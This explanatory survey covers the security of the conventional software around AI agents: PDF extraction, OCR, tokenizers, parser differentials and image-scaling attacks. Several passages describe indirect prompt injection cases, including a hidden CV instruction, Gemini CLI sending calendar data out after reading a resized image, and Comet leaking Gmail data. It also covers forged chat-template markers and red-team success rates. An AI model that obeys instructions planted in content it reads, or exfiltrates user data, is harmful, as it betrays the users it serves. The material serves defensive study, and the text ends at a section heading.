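# Security of the conventional code around AI agents: image resizers, document parsers, OCR, tokenizers and retrieval formatters

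## What happens between a file and a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a sequence of tokens, which are numbered units, usually words or pieces of words. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools that can, for example, search a mailbox, open a file, run a command or send a message. The model picks a tool, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

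A language model receives a PDF or photograph only after other programs have processed it. These programs are part of the glue code, the conventional, non-learned software that prepares a model's input or handles its output. A file's ingestion path is the chain of programs it passes through on its way to the model. Liu and Ming (2026) observe in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that earlier research on hostile documents largely treated this layer as a black box. The layer deserves closer study because an attacker who can send a file can also tailor it to a particular program on the path. Two practical questions are whether a flaw in the glue code affects every model behind it, however the developer trained that model, and whether a developer who tests only the model misses the flaw.

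### One PDF, step by step

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a report that a supplier sent. The report is a PDF with a photograph on page three.

Email carries attachments as plain characters, so a decoder first turns those characters back into the bytes of the PDF. PDFs usually store pages and pictures in compressed form, so more decoders then decompress them. One of these turns the photograph's compressed data into a grid of coloured pixels.

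Many services then draw every page as a picture. Anthropic's *PDF support* says that the system for the company's Claude models converts each page into an image and supplies the page's extracted text beside it. Large images need a resizer, which turns a grid of pixels into a smaller one. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. The model uses one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so the scan would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. The limit for models on the standard resolution tier is 1,568, so the service shrinks the scan to 924 by 1,307 pixels, which removes about a quarter of the pixels. On the high-resolution tier the scan would keep its size. People who send images can shrink them beforehand and inspect the result, but people who send PDFs cannot, because the service draws the pages at dimensions the sender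 does not control.

The words on the page can also reach the model through a text extractor, which reads the PDF's internal objects and returns a string of characters without using the drawn page. A PDF stores text as numeric codes. Each code selects a shape from a font, and separate tables in the file can map the same codes to letters so that search and copying work. Liu and Ming explain that the format was designed to keep drawing and extraction independent, long before anyone fed PDFs to language models. A scanned page may have no machine-readable text, in which case optical character recognition (OCR) takes in the page image and returns the characters it recognises. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, notes that many deployed systems combine text extraction with OCR as the fallback.

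A text cleaner then takes the raw text, with its broken words, page numbers and stray spaces, and makes it more regular. Language-processing systems have often cleaned text much more heavily. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, 2023) lists converting text to lower case, removing very common words and trimming words to their stems.

A short report can go to the model whole. For long documents and large collections, developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of text for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input before it answers. OpenAI's *File inputs* points developers to retrieval for large files. For retrieval, a passage splitter divides the cleaned text into short passages, and a search step selects a few of them. A retrieval formatter then combines the selected passages into one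 block of text, perhaps with a file name or page number attached to each.

By now the assistant's software holds several messages: the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request, and a tool result that contains the supplier's report. The chat template, a fixed pattern, lays these out as one sequence of text, with markers that show each message's start and source. The tokenizer then converts the text into token numbers. Anthropic estimates that the text of a typical PDF page takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. Some of the markers have reserved tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. When the model answers with a tool call, more glue code parses the answer and runs the tool.

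The path varies between products and sometimes within one. For a PDF, OpenAI sends the model both text and page images, but for a Word document it sends only text, so the model never receives a photograph in a Word file. Google's *Document understanding* gives different page sizes from Anthropic's, with large pages shrunk to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and small pages enlarged to 768 by 768. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?* says that Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding one page to a 100-page report would therefore stop the supplier's photograph from reaching the model.

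### The user's view and the model's view

The user's view of an input is what a person sees, such as the page in a PDF viewer. The model's view is what the model receives after the ingestion path processes that input. In the example, the model's view consists of shrunken page images and a string of extracted text that the user has probably never looked at.

Liu and Ming define a testable relation between what a human sees in a document and the text an extractor produces. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a human can see in document D, and let X<sub>e</sub>(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces. *Soundness* requires that X<sub>e</sub>(D) contain no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. *Completeness* requires that X<sub>e</sub>(D) omit nothing from V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction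 changes the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. This restriction is sensible because the two views always differ somewhat, and losing a detail such as a page number seldom does harm.

Software interfaces can make the difference hard to notice. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security firm Trail of Bits on images that show something else after shrinking, found that Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one. The firm recommends that products always show users a preview of the model's actual input. Even an accurate preview of text can miss a difference, because, as *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out, the same characters can reach a model as different token sequences while the request, the served text and the audit log look identical.

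### Indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that override those of its developer or user. The attacker may type the instructions directly or plant them in data that an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a document. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for the second case. They found that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the user could not see the text.

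*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. An agent consults external content to complete a user's task, and an attacker controls part of that content. The agent needs the content as information, but the attacker has no right to direct the agent. The Record relays an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview, and the system obeys the sentence instead of reading it as part of the document.

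Prompt injection can do more harm when the model has tools. An injected chatbot may give a biased answer that someone relies on, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that an agent can also navigate, choose tools and act on what it reads. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, which then sent the user's calendar data to an outside address. The configuration approved tool calls automatically, so the user didn't have to confirm anything. In a separate audit of Perplexity's Comet browser, Trail of Bits identified four injection techniques that could make the browser's assistant leak private Gmail data.

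Indirect injection can work without a flaw in glue code. An instruction in plain sight on page one of the supplier's report might work. A glue-code flaw can help the attacker by hiding the instruction, so that a user who checks the page finds nothing wrong, or by making the attacker's text look like a message from the user or the developer.

### Three kinds of failure

In a parser differential, two programs read the same bytes and reach different results, though each may be working as its makers intended. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the general case an interpretation conflict. Its entry *Interpretation Conflict* defines this as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another and then acting incorrectly based on its perception of the other's state. The parent category, which Y-Security's *CWE-436* reproduces, refers to "Multiple Correctly-Behaving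 Entities". In the example, the viewer on the user's screen and the text extractor on the server might interpret the supplier's PDF differently. Liu and Ming trace such PDFs to gaps that the PDF standard permits or that implementations tolerate, so there may be no single vendor with a bug to fix.

*Software can treat data as structure.* Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces this weakness to telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as voices, which let callers whistle commands. The phone companies fixed it by moving the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection is a version of the same weakness in databases, where text from a user becomes part of a query. In an LLM application, the weakness is in the chat template. If content in a tool result imitates the template's markers, the model may receive what looks like a new message from someone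 with more authority. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) compares this to SQL injection and explains the usual remedy, which is to use special tokens that only the template can introduce.

That remedy protects the boundaries between messages, but it cannot stop a model from acting on persuasive text inside a message. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that LLMs inherently do not distinguish instructions from data, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". An agent with a fully repaired tokenizer can therefore still follow instructions in an untrusted PDF.

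*A program has an ordinary software bug.* An image decoder might write past the end of its memory when it reads a malformed file, then crash or run the attacker's code. This can happen before the model receives any tokens. Such bugs often get a CVE, the public identifier of a disclosed software vulnerability, and then a patch. Unsafe file formats are a related risk. Malicious files in pickle, a Python format for saved objects, can compromise models or the infrastructure around them, and Trail of Bits built a scanner to detect them.

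Some real attacks involve more than one kind of failure. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the resized image differed from the one the user had chosen, and the model then treated the text in it as an instruction.

### Where glue code is itself learned

"Non-learned" describes resizers and decoders well enough but is a poor description of OCR. Classical OCR worked in separate steps, such as finding the characters, measuring their features and classifying them. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) explains that current vision-language models instead map the image directly to text, and that they can fill in an illegible word by inferring a plausible one from its surroundings. An OCR component of this type can fail in the ways that other models fail, including by guessing. OpenAI's spreadsheet handling also includes a learned step, since its service parses up to the first 1,000 rows of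 each sheet and adds a model-written summary. These components act as glue code because they sit upstream of the model that answers the user, but they also rely on models themselves.

Reserved tokens are a subtler case. The tokenizer is conventional software that assigns a number to a marker, but the number affects the model only because training attached a learned vector to it and showed the model that vector at genuine message boundaries. Zhan and colleagues traced much of a forged marker's influence to that single vector. In every pair of base and instruction-tuned models they tested, instruction tuning had strengthened the preference for the reserved marker. For image scaling, by contrast, Quiring notes that an attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm but nothing about the model. Whether a flaw "carries across models" may therefore depend on whether the question is about the input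 that reaches the model or the model's response to it.

### Delivery, recovery and action

An attack through a file has three stages. In *delivery*, the attacker's content reaches the model. In *recovery*, the model reads that content as the attacker intended, which can fail if, for example, shrinking an image blurs its text too much. In *action*, the agent acts on the content. Each stage depends on the one before, so harmful actions can be rare even when delivery almost always succeeds.

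Planted instructions can reach a model much more often than they achieve the attacker's objective. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, from the Chinese company Tencent, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source agent framework 14,560 times with one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and planted instructions in web pages, emails, documents and other content. Harmless stand-ins replaced the sensitive tools and logged every attempt to use them. Under rule-based scoring, 5.6% of runs met the attacker's full objective. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the run met neither the full nor the partial criterion for success, and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal.

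Attacks succeeded far more often when the objective was only to make the model output a particular string (3 of the 35 objectives) than when it required a tool call with the right arguments (the other 32). An LLM judge awarded full success in 35.7% of runs for the output-only objectives and 2.5% for those that needed a tool. Every objective had the same number of runs, so the three output-only objectives account for more than half of the full successes but under a tenth of the runs, a difference that a single pooled attack success rate would have hidden. The study does not isolate recovery, because its scoring cannot always distinguish failed runs in which the model misread the content from those in which it read the content and carried on with the user's task.

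Other studies define a successful attack differently. Liu and Ming test whether altered text gets through the extractor and changes the model's answers, using harmless claims and no tool actions. Zhan and colleagues count a success on the InjecAgent benchmark when the model's next output includes a call to the attacker's tool. AgentDojo, another benchmark they use, checks whether the agent achieves the injected goal over several turns. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, requires that the injection influence the agent's actions or decisions, so an agent that quotes the planted instruction and declines it counts as uncompromised, even though delivery and recovery both succeeded.

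## How two programs can read the same file differently

A parser is a program, or part of one, that takes in a string of bytes and works out its structure, such as where one field ends and the next begins. A parser differential is a difference in how two parsers interpret the same input. Security engineers dealt with these differences long before language models read files. They become a security problem when one program (the checker) approves an input and another (the consumer) parses it differently and acts on it, because the checker has then approved content that the consumer never uses.

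In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith start by defining a parser differential as a case where two parsers accept the same valid input but build different parse trees, which record how the parts of the input nest. Many of their 18 published examples do not fit this definition. Often the input is malformed and both parsers should have rejected it. In other cases, the programs would disagree even if their parse trees were identical. GitLab, for instance, had a front-end server that rewrote certain upload requests before they reached the main application. The application applied an optional header that changes a request's type, but the front end did not process that header, so an upload could pass through as some other kind of request.

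### Where the disagreements come from

Some specifications allow programs to interpret the same input differently. The standard for JSON, a very common data exchange format, recommends but does not require that the names within an object be unique. It requires parsers to accept every conforming input but does not say which value to use when a name is repeated. Two parsers can therefore both follow the standard and return different values. Programs also differ in how they handle repeated parameters in a web address. Ali and Smith report that Go's HTTP package returns the first value while Django, a Python web framework, returns the last. Both projects document their behaviour, so neither has a bug, but a system that combines them might have one.

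Formats can also store the same information twice by design. Cisco Talos explains that each file in a ZIP archive has a header immediately before its data and a more detailed one in a directory at the end of the archive. If the two conflict, what a program reads depends on which header it uses.

Two programs can also read the same file differently because they handle errors differently. In his specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped independently written programs work together, but Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that it also made parsing less consistent and therefore less secure. A standard may define valid input precisely and still leave each programmer to decide what to do with invalid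 input. In 2020 a researcher known as Siguza showed that several XML parsers inside Apple's iOS accepted the same malformed comment but disagreed about where it ended. Since iOS stores permissions in XML, text that one parser skipped as a comment could grant permissions when another parser read it.

### Certificate names

A secure website identifies itself with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a named site. The authority is the checker, and the visitor's browser is the consumer. Before signing, the authority confirms that the applicant controls the site, most commonly by emailing the domain's registered contacts.

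In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) found that programs differed in how they read certificate requests containing more than one site name. OpenSSL, a widely used library, returned only the first name. Internet Explorer's library accepted every name, and Firefox's accepted only the last. A certificate authority using OpenSSL could confirm that an applicant owned one site and then sign a certificate that browsers would accept for a bank's site.

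They also found that programs can differ on where a single name ends. Some store the length of a text and read that many characters, while others read until they meet an end marker. If the marker occurs inside a name, the certificate authority may read the whole name and find the applicant's own domain, while the browser stops at the marker and finds the bank's. Sassaman and colleagues point out that the authority read the name correctly, so a more careful check would not have helped unless the authority also knew how browsers would read it. Kaminsky and colleagues described responsibility for repairs as "smeared" across browser makers, library maintainers and certificate authorities.

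### Android's "master key" flaw

Android apps are ZIP archives signed by their developers. A ZIP archive can contain two entries with the same name. When an app's archive contained such duplicates, Android's verifier checked the last one against the signed list of contents, but its loader used the first. An attacker could therefore change an app's code without invalidating the signature. NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail* lists Android versions 1.6 to 4.2 as affected. The vulnerability record *APK duplicate file* (2013) credits Jeff Forristal of the firm Bluebox with discovering the flaw, and dates the patch to February 2013 and Bluebox's report to July.

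According to Ali and Smith, the parsers read the file differently because the Java parser stored entries in a data structure where a later item overwrites an earlier one with the same name, while the C parser used a structure that returns the earlier item. Both parsers were written on the assumption that duplicates would not occur. Android needed unique names but used an existing container format that does not guarantee them.

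Jay Freeman documented a related Android flaw with a different cause. Android's verifier treated a length field as a signed number, so it interpreted a large value as negative and read the file's data from the wrong place. As a result, Android again verified different bytes from the ones it extracted.

### Signed PDFs

*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) describes attacks on contracts and similar documents that one party drafts and another signs. The attacker prepares a PDF with hidden content, and the signer reviews the visible page and signs it. The attacker then appends a change that reveals the hidden content. PDF allows such additions, known as incremental updates, and they leave the signed bytes unchanged. The victim's viewer therefore reports a valid signature over text that the signer never saw.

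Sixteen of 29 PDF viewers, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, were vulnerable to shadow documents. Viewers had already added defences against earlier attacks of this sort, which relied on malformed updates, but the shadow documents complied with the standard and used only changes that viewers treated as harmless. Viewers could warn users about any content added after a signature, but the warning would also appear on legitimate documents, because a second signature on a contract is itself an incremental update.

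The attack works only if the attacker can place content in the file before anyone signs it. It only loosely fits the definition of a parser differential, because the file grows between signing and reading. Ali and Smith classify it as a disagreement between a computer and a person. The software has recorded that the document was changed after it was signed, but the reader may take "signed" to mean that the changes came first.

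### ZIP archives across 50 parsers

The Android flaw concerned one pair of programs. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such disagreements are across 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages. The researchers built a differential fuzzer, a tool that generates many altered files, feeds each to several programs and records where the results differ. They used it to identify 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new.

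Yufan You and colleagues tested 50 archive parsers, which form 1,225 pairs, on sample files built for each type of ambiguity. In 1,221 of those pairs, at least one type made the two parsers disagree. The files were deliberately ambiguous, so the result does not show that parsers usually disagree about ordinary archives. A pair is a security risk only if someone uses one parser to check files that the other will open.

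Some products check a ZIP archive with one parser and open it with another. An email gateway could scan one version of an archive's contents while the recipient's software extracted another, which let a malicious attachment through. In Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications, a signed archive nested inside another still passed signature verification after someone had tampered with it. The study led to CVEs for Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot, and to bounties from Gmail and two other email providers. Modern office documents are also ZIP archives, and the researchers showed that they could spoof the content of these documents. An assistant that accepts Word files therefore has to parse ZIP archives, which its developers may overlook.

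### The language-theoretic argument

Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and others argue that programmers should treat the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings defined by exact rules. This approach is called *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. In their model of communication, a sender encodes a message M with a function E, and a receiver decodes it with a function D. If D(E(M)) ≠ M, the receiver may do something the sender did not expect, and an attacker can look for messages that cause this. For a checker and a consumer, the corresponding requirement is D<sub>checker</sub>(x) = D<sub>consumer</sub>(x) for every input x that the checker approves.

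The practical advice is to define the input language exactly, check the whole input against that definition before acting on any of it, and make sure every component parses it the same way. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) summarise this in a replacement for Postel's advice: "Be definite about what you accept." They would still tolerate an unknown error code in a fixed-length field, because it does not affect how a program reads the rest of the message, but not a damaged length field, which can change the meaning of everything after it.

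Testing can find disagreements between two parsers for a complex format, but no general procedure can certify that none remain. A grammar is a set of rules that generates a language, and computer scientists rank grammars by how powerful a machine is needed to recognise their languages. For deterministic context-free grammars, a fairly simple class that includes the grammars of several databases, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars generate the same language. For context-free grammars in general, no algorithm can decide this in every case. Most network protocols and many file formats are more complex still, because they contain length fields that control how later bytes are read.

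Ali and Smith qualify this result. L(G) = L(H) means only that two grammars accept the same strings, whereas security also requires that they produce the same parse trees. Whether two grammars meet this stricter condition is decidable for all context-free grammars. Adding a pair of brackets around the output of every rule records the tree and puts the grammars in a simpler class that an algorithm can compare. However, much software has no explicit grammar to compare. Parsing code is often scattered through the program, and one parser that Ali and Smith examined just ran a text-search command to look for a keyword.

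Sharing a grammar avoids the comparison. Dejector, a defence against SQL injection that Sassaman and colleagues describe, takes a set of known-good database queries and keeps only the grammar rules needed to produce them. It then rejects any query with a different structure. Dejector uses the PostgreSQL database's own grammar. Several rival tools used a different version of SQL, so they risked approving a query that the database would read differently. The drawback is that Dejector depends on one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

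### Why real formats resist this advice

PDF is a hard case for the theory. Sassaman and colleagues themselves name it as a format for which no program can always decide whether a file is valid, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript. A developer could define a safer subset and reject everything else, but users would notice that some of their files no longer worked. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) compared five PDF parsers on a collection of real government files. With all five included, every file counted as inconsistent, so a service that required all five to agree would have rejected the whole collection. Leaving out one parser, caradoc, removed most of the inconsistencies.

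Alpha-Omega (2025) notes that backwards compatibility also keeps old archive features, and their bugs, in support for long periods. The advice to use one parser assumes that one organisation chooses both programs. In email, for example, Chen (2026) observes in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* that security gateways and mail clients frequently use different parsers, decoders and methods of error recovery.

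Strictness is more practical where one organisation controls which files are accepted. The Python Package Index (PyPI) distributes Python software, much of it as ZIP-based packages. It began to reject ambiguous archives after developers discovered that uv, a popular installer, extracted some archives differently from many other installers. PyPI announced the change in *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025). It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the difference, and it expected the new rules to affect few projects. Astral, which makes uv, patched the installer but warned that packages from other indexes might still need checking. PyPI only had to refuse the files that installers were likely to extract differently, which seems a more realistic goal for most systems than making every installer identical.

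The checker can instead parse a file and pass on a new copy built from the result. This can work only if the copy contains none of the original ambiguity. Zoom's chat server did something similar with messages in 2022, but malformed characters survived the rebuilding, and the recipient's program read one message as two.

When developers cannot be strict, they can still look for files that programs read differently, as the ZIP researchers did. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies the same method to Python's pickle format, where a difference between implementations can let a malicious file past a scanner. The method doesn't require a complete specification because it checks the programs against each other. But Ali and Smith warn that a fuzzer that compares only parse trees will miss differences in meaning, like the one at GitLab.

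### When the reader is a person or a model

People often act as checkers. In a 2003 flaw in Internet Explorer, the code that displayed a site's address stopped reading early, while the code that fetched the page read the whole address, so users saw a trusted name but visited a malicious site. In a malware campaign that HP reported in 2022, an attacker gave a file inside a PDF a name that read like part of the PDF reader's own confirmation message, which made the file appear safe. People also tolerate errors, as some programs do. The resulting message was ungrammatical, but Ali and Smith remark that a human reader helpfully corrects such errors.

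An AI assistant can reproduce this arrangement. The user looks over a document and hands it to the assistant, and the model works from whatever the ingestion path produced. If the difference arises between two conventional programs, such as a PDF viewer and a text extractor, the theory applies directly. A tester can give both programs the same file, compare the outputs and expect the same result next time. The theory applies equally to the commands an agent issues. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Adversa AI in which the command filters of ten out of eleven agents read commands differently from the shell that runs them.

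The theory is much less help with how a person or a model interprets a document. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge this limit for people. When earlier theorists extended engineering models of communication to human conversation, critics rightly objected that nobody can measure whether one person's decoding matches another's encoding. Sufficiently simple programs do allow such a test, but a language model has no grammar for a document's meaning that anyone could compare with the user's understanding. Sassaman and colleagues' definition of a parser differential also excludes cases in which two receivers decode a message the same way and then act differently. Two models that receive identical tokens and respond differently therefore fall outside the definition, even if only one obeys a planted instruction.

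LangSec's remedies only partly apply here, for the same reason. A developer can define a strict grammar for the file format and for the structure of the prompt, but not for the natural language inside them. No known grammar separates a supplier's honest request from a hostile one. The model cannot serve as the check that rejects malformed input either, because it computes a continuation for any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary. A person and a model also cannot follow LangSec's remedy of using one parser, but a product can give them the same version of the document, for instance by showing the model a picture of the page that the user sees. This removes disagreements between the viewer and the text extractor, but the model may still misread the picture.

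## How shrinking an image can change what it shows

AI products often shrink the picture a user sees before the model processes it. Some resizers calculate the smaller picture from a small, predictable set of pixels in the original. In an image-scaling attack, an attacker changes only those pixels, making an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows something else after shrinking. Most of the research explaining this attack dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "sheep", but Trail of Bits has since used the same weakness against current AI products.

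### Downscaling as sampling

Consider a single row of n pixels that a resizer reduces to n′ pixels. The *scaling ratio* is β = n/n′, so a row of 3,000 pixels reduced to 300 has a ratio of 10. As Quiring, Klein and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), the resizer calculates output pixel p by going to the position g(p) = p·β in the source row and taking a weighted average of the pixels around it. The function that supplies the weights is the *kernel*, w, and the number of source pixels it spans is the kernel width, σ. In symbols,

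d<sub>p</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> w(g(p) − u) · s(u),

where s(u) is the brightness of source pixel u and d<sub>p</sub> is the brightness of output pixel p. In a colour image, the same calculation applies to each colour separately.

The common algorithms differ mainly in their kernels. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a kernel width of 1 and copies the closest source pixel. In their basic forms, bilinear and bicubic scaling have kernel widths of 2 and 4, and both give more weight to pixels near the sampling position.

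The ratio β is also the distance from one sampling position to the next. If that distance is greater than the kernel width, the resizer skips pixels. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with nine pixels from one row and a bilinear kernel. The first sampling position is 3.5, halfway between the third and fourth pixels, so the first output pixel is ½s(3) + ½s(4). The next position is 7, so the second output pixel is s(7). The other six pixels have no effect. If all nine pixels are white and someone turns the third, fourth and seventh black, the output is entirely black, although two-thirds of the source is still white.

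In a full image the resizer skips pixels in both directions. Let r be the fraction of source pixels that affect the result. With h for horizontal and v for vertical, Quiring and colleagues give the bound

r ≤ (σ<sub>h</sub> σ<sub>v</sub>) / (β<sub>h</sub> β<sub>v</sub>).

When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, at most 1/16 of its pixels can affect the result with a kernel width of 1, 4/16 with a width of 2, and 16/16 with a width of 4. An attacker usually cannot control the kernel but can submit a larger image, and for a given kernel, the fraction of pixels that matter falls with the square of the shrinking ratio. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, shows a picture of a sloth, 3,744 by 6,660 pixels, that becomes a picture of a shark when shrunk to 299 by 299. The resizer used four source pixels for each output pixel, so at most 1.4% of the original pixels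 determined what the classifier received.

Ordinary ratios are smaller. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), a study of AI image editors, gives a range of 1.7 to 7.1 per side for a 12-megapixel photo. The A4 scan described earlier has a ratio of only about 1.16, since Anthropic's service shrinks its height from 1,520 to 1,307 pixels. Even a two-pixel kernel would cover every pixel at that ratio, so an attacker could hide little in the image.

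### Aliasing and the Nyquist condition

Signal processing offers another way to describe the problem. Any row of pixels is equivalent to a sum of waves, in which slow waves represent broad areas of light and dark and fast waves represent fine detail. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can reproduce a signal only if the sampling rate f<sub>T</sub> is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal:

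f<sub>T</sub> ≥ 2 · f<sub>max</sub>.

To preserve the finest pattern in an image, a resizer needs at least two samples from each repetition. Suppose a row alternates between black and white at every pixel. A resizer that keeps every second pixel returns a row that is all black or all white, depending on which pixel it starts with. Neither resembles the original, which would look grey from a distance. This kind of false result is called *aliasing*.

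A resizer can prevent aliasing by blurring the image before sampling it, as wider kernels effectively do, which removes detail too fine for the smaller size. Quiring and colleagues describe an image-scaling attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker adds fine detail at the resizer's sampling positions. At full size, a person sees the added detail as faint noise at most, but the resizer turns it into a picture.

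### The attack as an optimisation problem

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, define the attack in terms of a source image S, which the attacker wants people to see, and a smaller target image T, which the attacker wants the model to receive. The attack image is A = S + Δ, where Δ is the set of changes to the source pixels. The attacker wants the smallest change that makes the shrunken image match the target:

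minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε,

with every pixel of A inside the normal range, such as 0 to 255. The expression ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared pixel changes, so keeping it small keeps A close to S. The constraint limits the largest difference between the shrunken image and the target at any single pixel to a tolerance ε.

Popular imaging libraries resize an image horizontally and then vertically, and each step consists of weighted sums. The whole operation can therefore be written with two matrices of fixed weights:

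scale(S + Δ) = L · (S + Δ) · R.

If the source has m rows and n columns and the output has m′ rows and n′ columns, then L is an m′ × m matrix and R is an n × n′ matrix. Their entries depend on the scaling algorithm and the two image sizes, but not on what the picture shows.

The model is not part of this problem, so an image-scaling attack differs from an *adversarial example*, which is an image with small changes that cause a model to misclassify it. A classifier that resisted every adversarial example would still be vulnerable to image scaling, because it would receive a clear picture of a wolf and correctly label it a wolf.

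The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size. To test how much the size matters, Lohn hid pictures in 1,000 images so that they would appear when the images were scaled to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception V3. Another classifier, VGG16, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. It identified the hidden pictures correctly no more often than chance, but its accuracy on the visible pictures still fell from 71% to 34%. Lohn also made a version of the sloth image that became a shark at Inception's input size and a boat at VGG16's. The same file can therefore give two models different pictures because their input sizes differ, regardless of how they were trained.

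### From sheep to wolf

Xiao and colleagues tested Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks. They built a classifier with each that accepted images of 224 by 224 pixels, and supplied a 672 by 224 pixel picture of a sheep that turned into a picture of a wolf when shrunk to that size. In their Caffe example, the classifier labelled the image "White Wolf". The default scaling algorithm in all three frameworks was vulnerable. They did not demonstrate the attack on two less common algorithms, area and Lanczos scaling, but warned against assuming that those were safe.

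Developers of such systems could rarely avoid resizing. All nine popular models the study examined required a fixed input size. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models, for example, took images of 200 by 66 pixels, and none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them produced that size.

The researchers also tested commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. These services did not disclose how they resized images, but the researchers inferred the settings within minutes by submitting test images and reading the labels. They collected 935 pictures from 17 categories, excluding sheep and similar animals, and altered each one so it would shrink to the same picture of a sheep.

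Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the highest-confidence label for all 935 images. Azure returned descriptions and tags instead of a single label, and tagged more than 60% of the images as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. These figures don't measure how often a person would have noticed the hidden sheep. All four companies acknowledged the report. When the study appeared, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes, while Microsoft was discussing possible solutions.

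Some conditions make the attack harder. If a service crops, rotates or filters an image before resizing it, the attacker has to know about that step and compensate for it. An image only slightly larger than the model's input has too few spare pixels to hide another picture in. Hiding a black picture in a white one leaves dark dots that people may notice, so a mostly blank page is probably a worse hiding place than a photograph with a lot of texture.

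People can also see the altered picture. Web browsers resize images when fitting them to a page or when a user zooms, and Xiao and colleagues reproduced the effect in several mainstream browsers. They suggest that an attacker could make a scanned contract that shows different terms to two people who view it at different sizes.

### Why some libraries resisted

To find the cause, Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three imaging libraries: OpenCV, which Caffe used; Pillow, which PyTorch used; and TensorFlow's own image module. They found that functions with the same name had different kernels. The table gives the kernel widths, in source pixels, for the versions they examined.

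| Library | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | β |
| TensorFlow | 1 | 2 | 4 | not available | β |
| Pillow | 1 | 2·β | 4·β | 6·β | β |

Most kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow stayed the same width however much the image shrank, while most in Pillow widened with the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 5, Pillow's bilinear kernel covered 10 pixels in each direction, compared with 2 in the other libraries. Pillow's kernels also overlapped, so changing a source pixel to control one output pixel affected neighbouring output pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling was the exception, and it was Pillow's default when developers used the library without PyTorch, so knowing that a product uses Pillow is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

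The researchers tested the effect of these differences with 600 pairs of photographs, scaling ratios from 2 to 10, and a classifier called VGG19. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's five most likely labels for the shrunken image included any of its five most likely labels for the target. The attack succeeded for every vulnerable algorithm and for Pillow's bicubic scaling, and in 87% of cases for Pillow's bilinear scaling. The researchers separately asked 36 people what they could see in a selection of the full-size images. At ratios above 5, most participants did not notice the hidden pictures in the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always noticed them in the images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, because the attack had to change so many pixels.

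A test that checked only the classifier's answers would have rated Pillow's bicubic scaling as vulnerable as OpenCV's. The only difference is that a user looking at the image can notice the attack on Pillow.

### Preventing the attack

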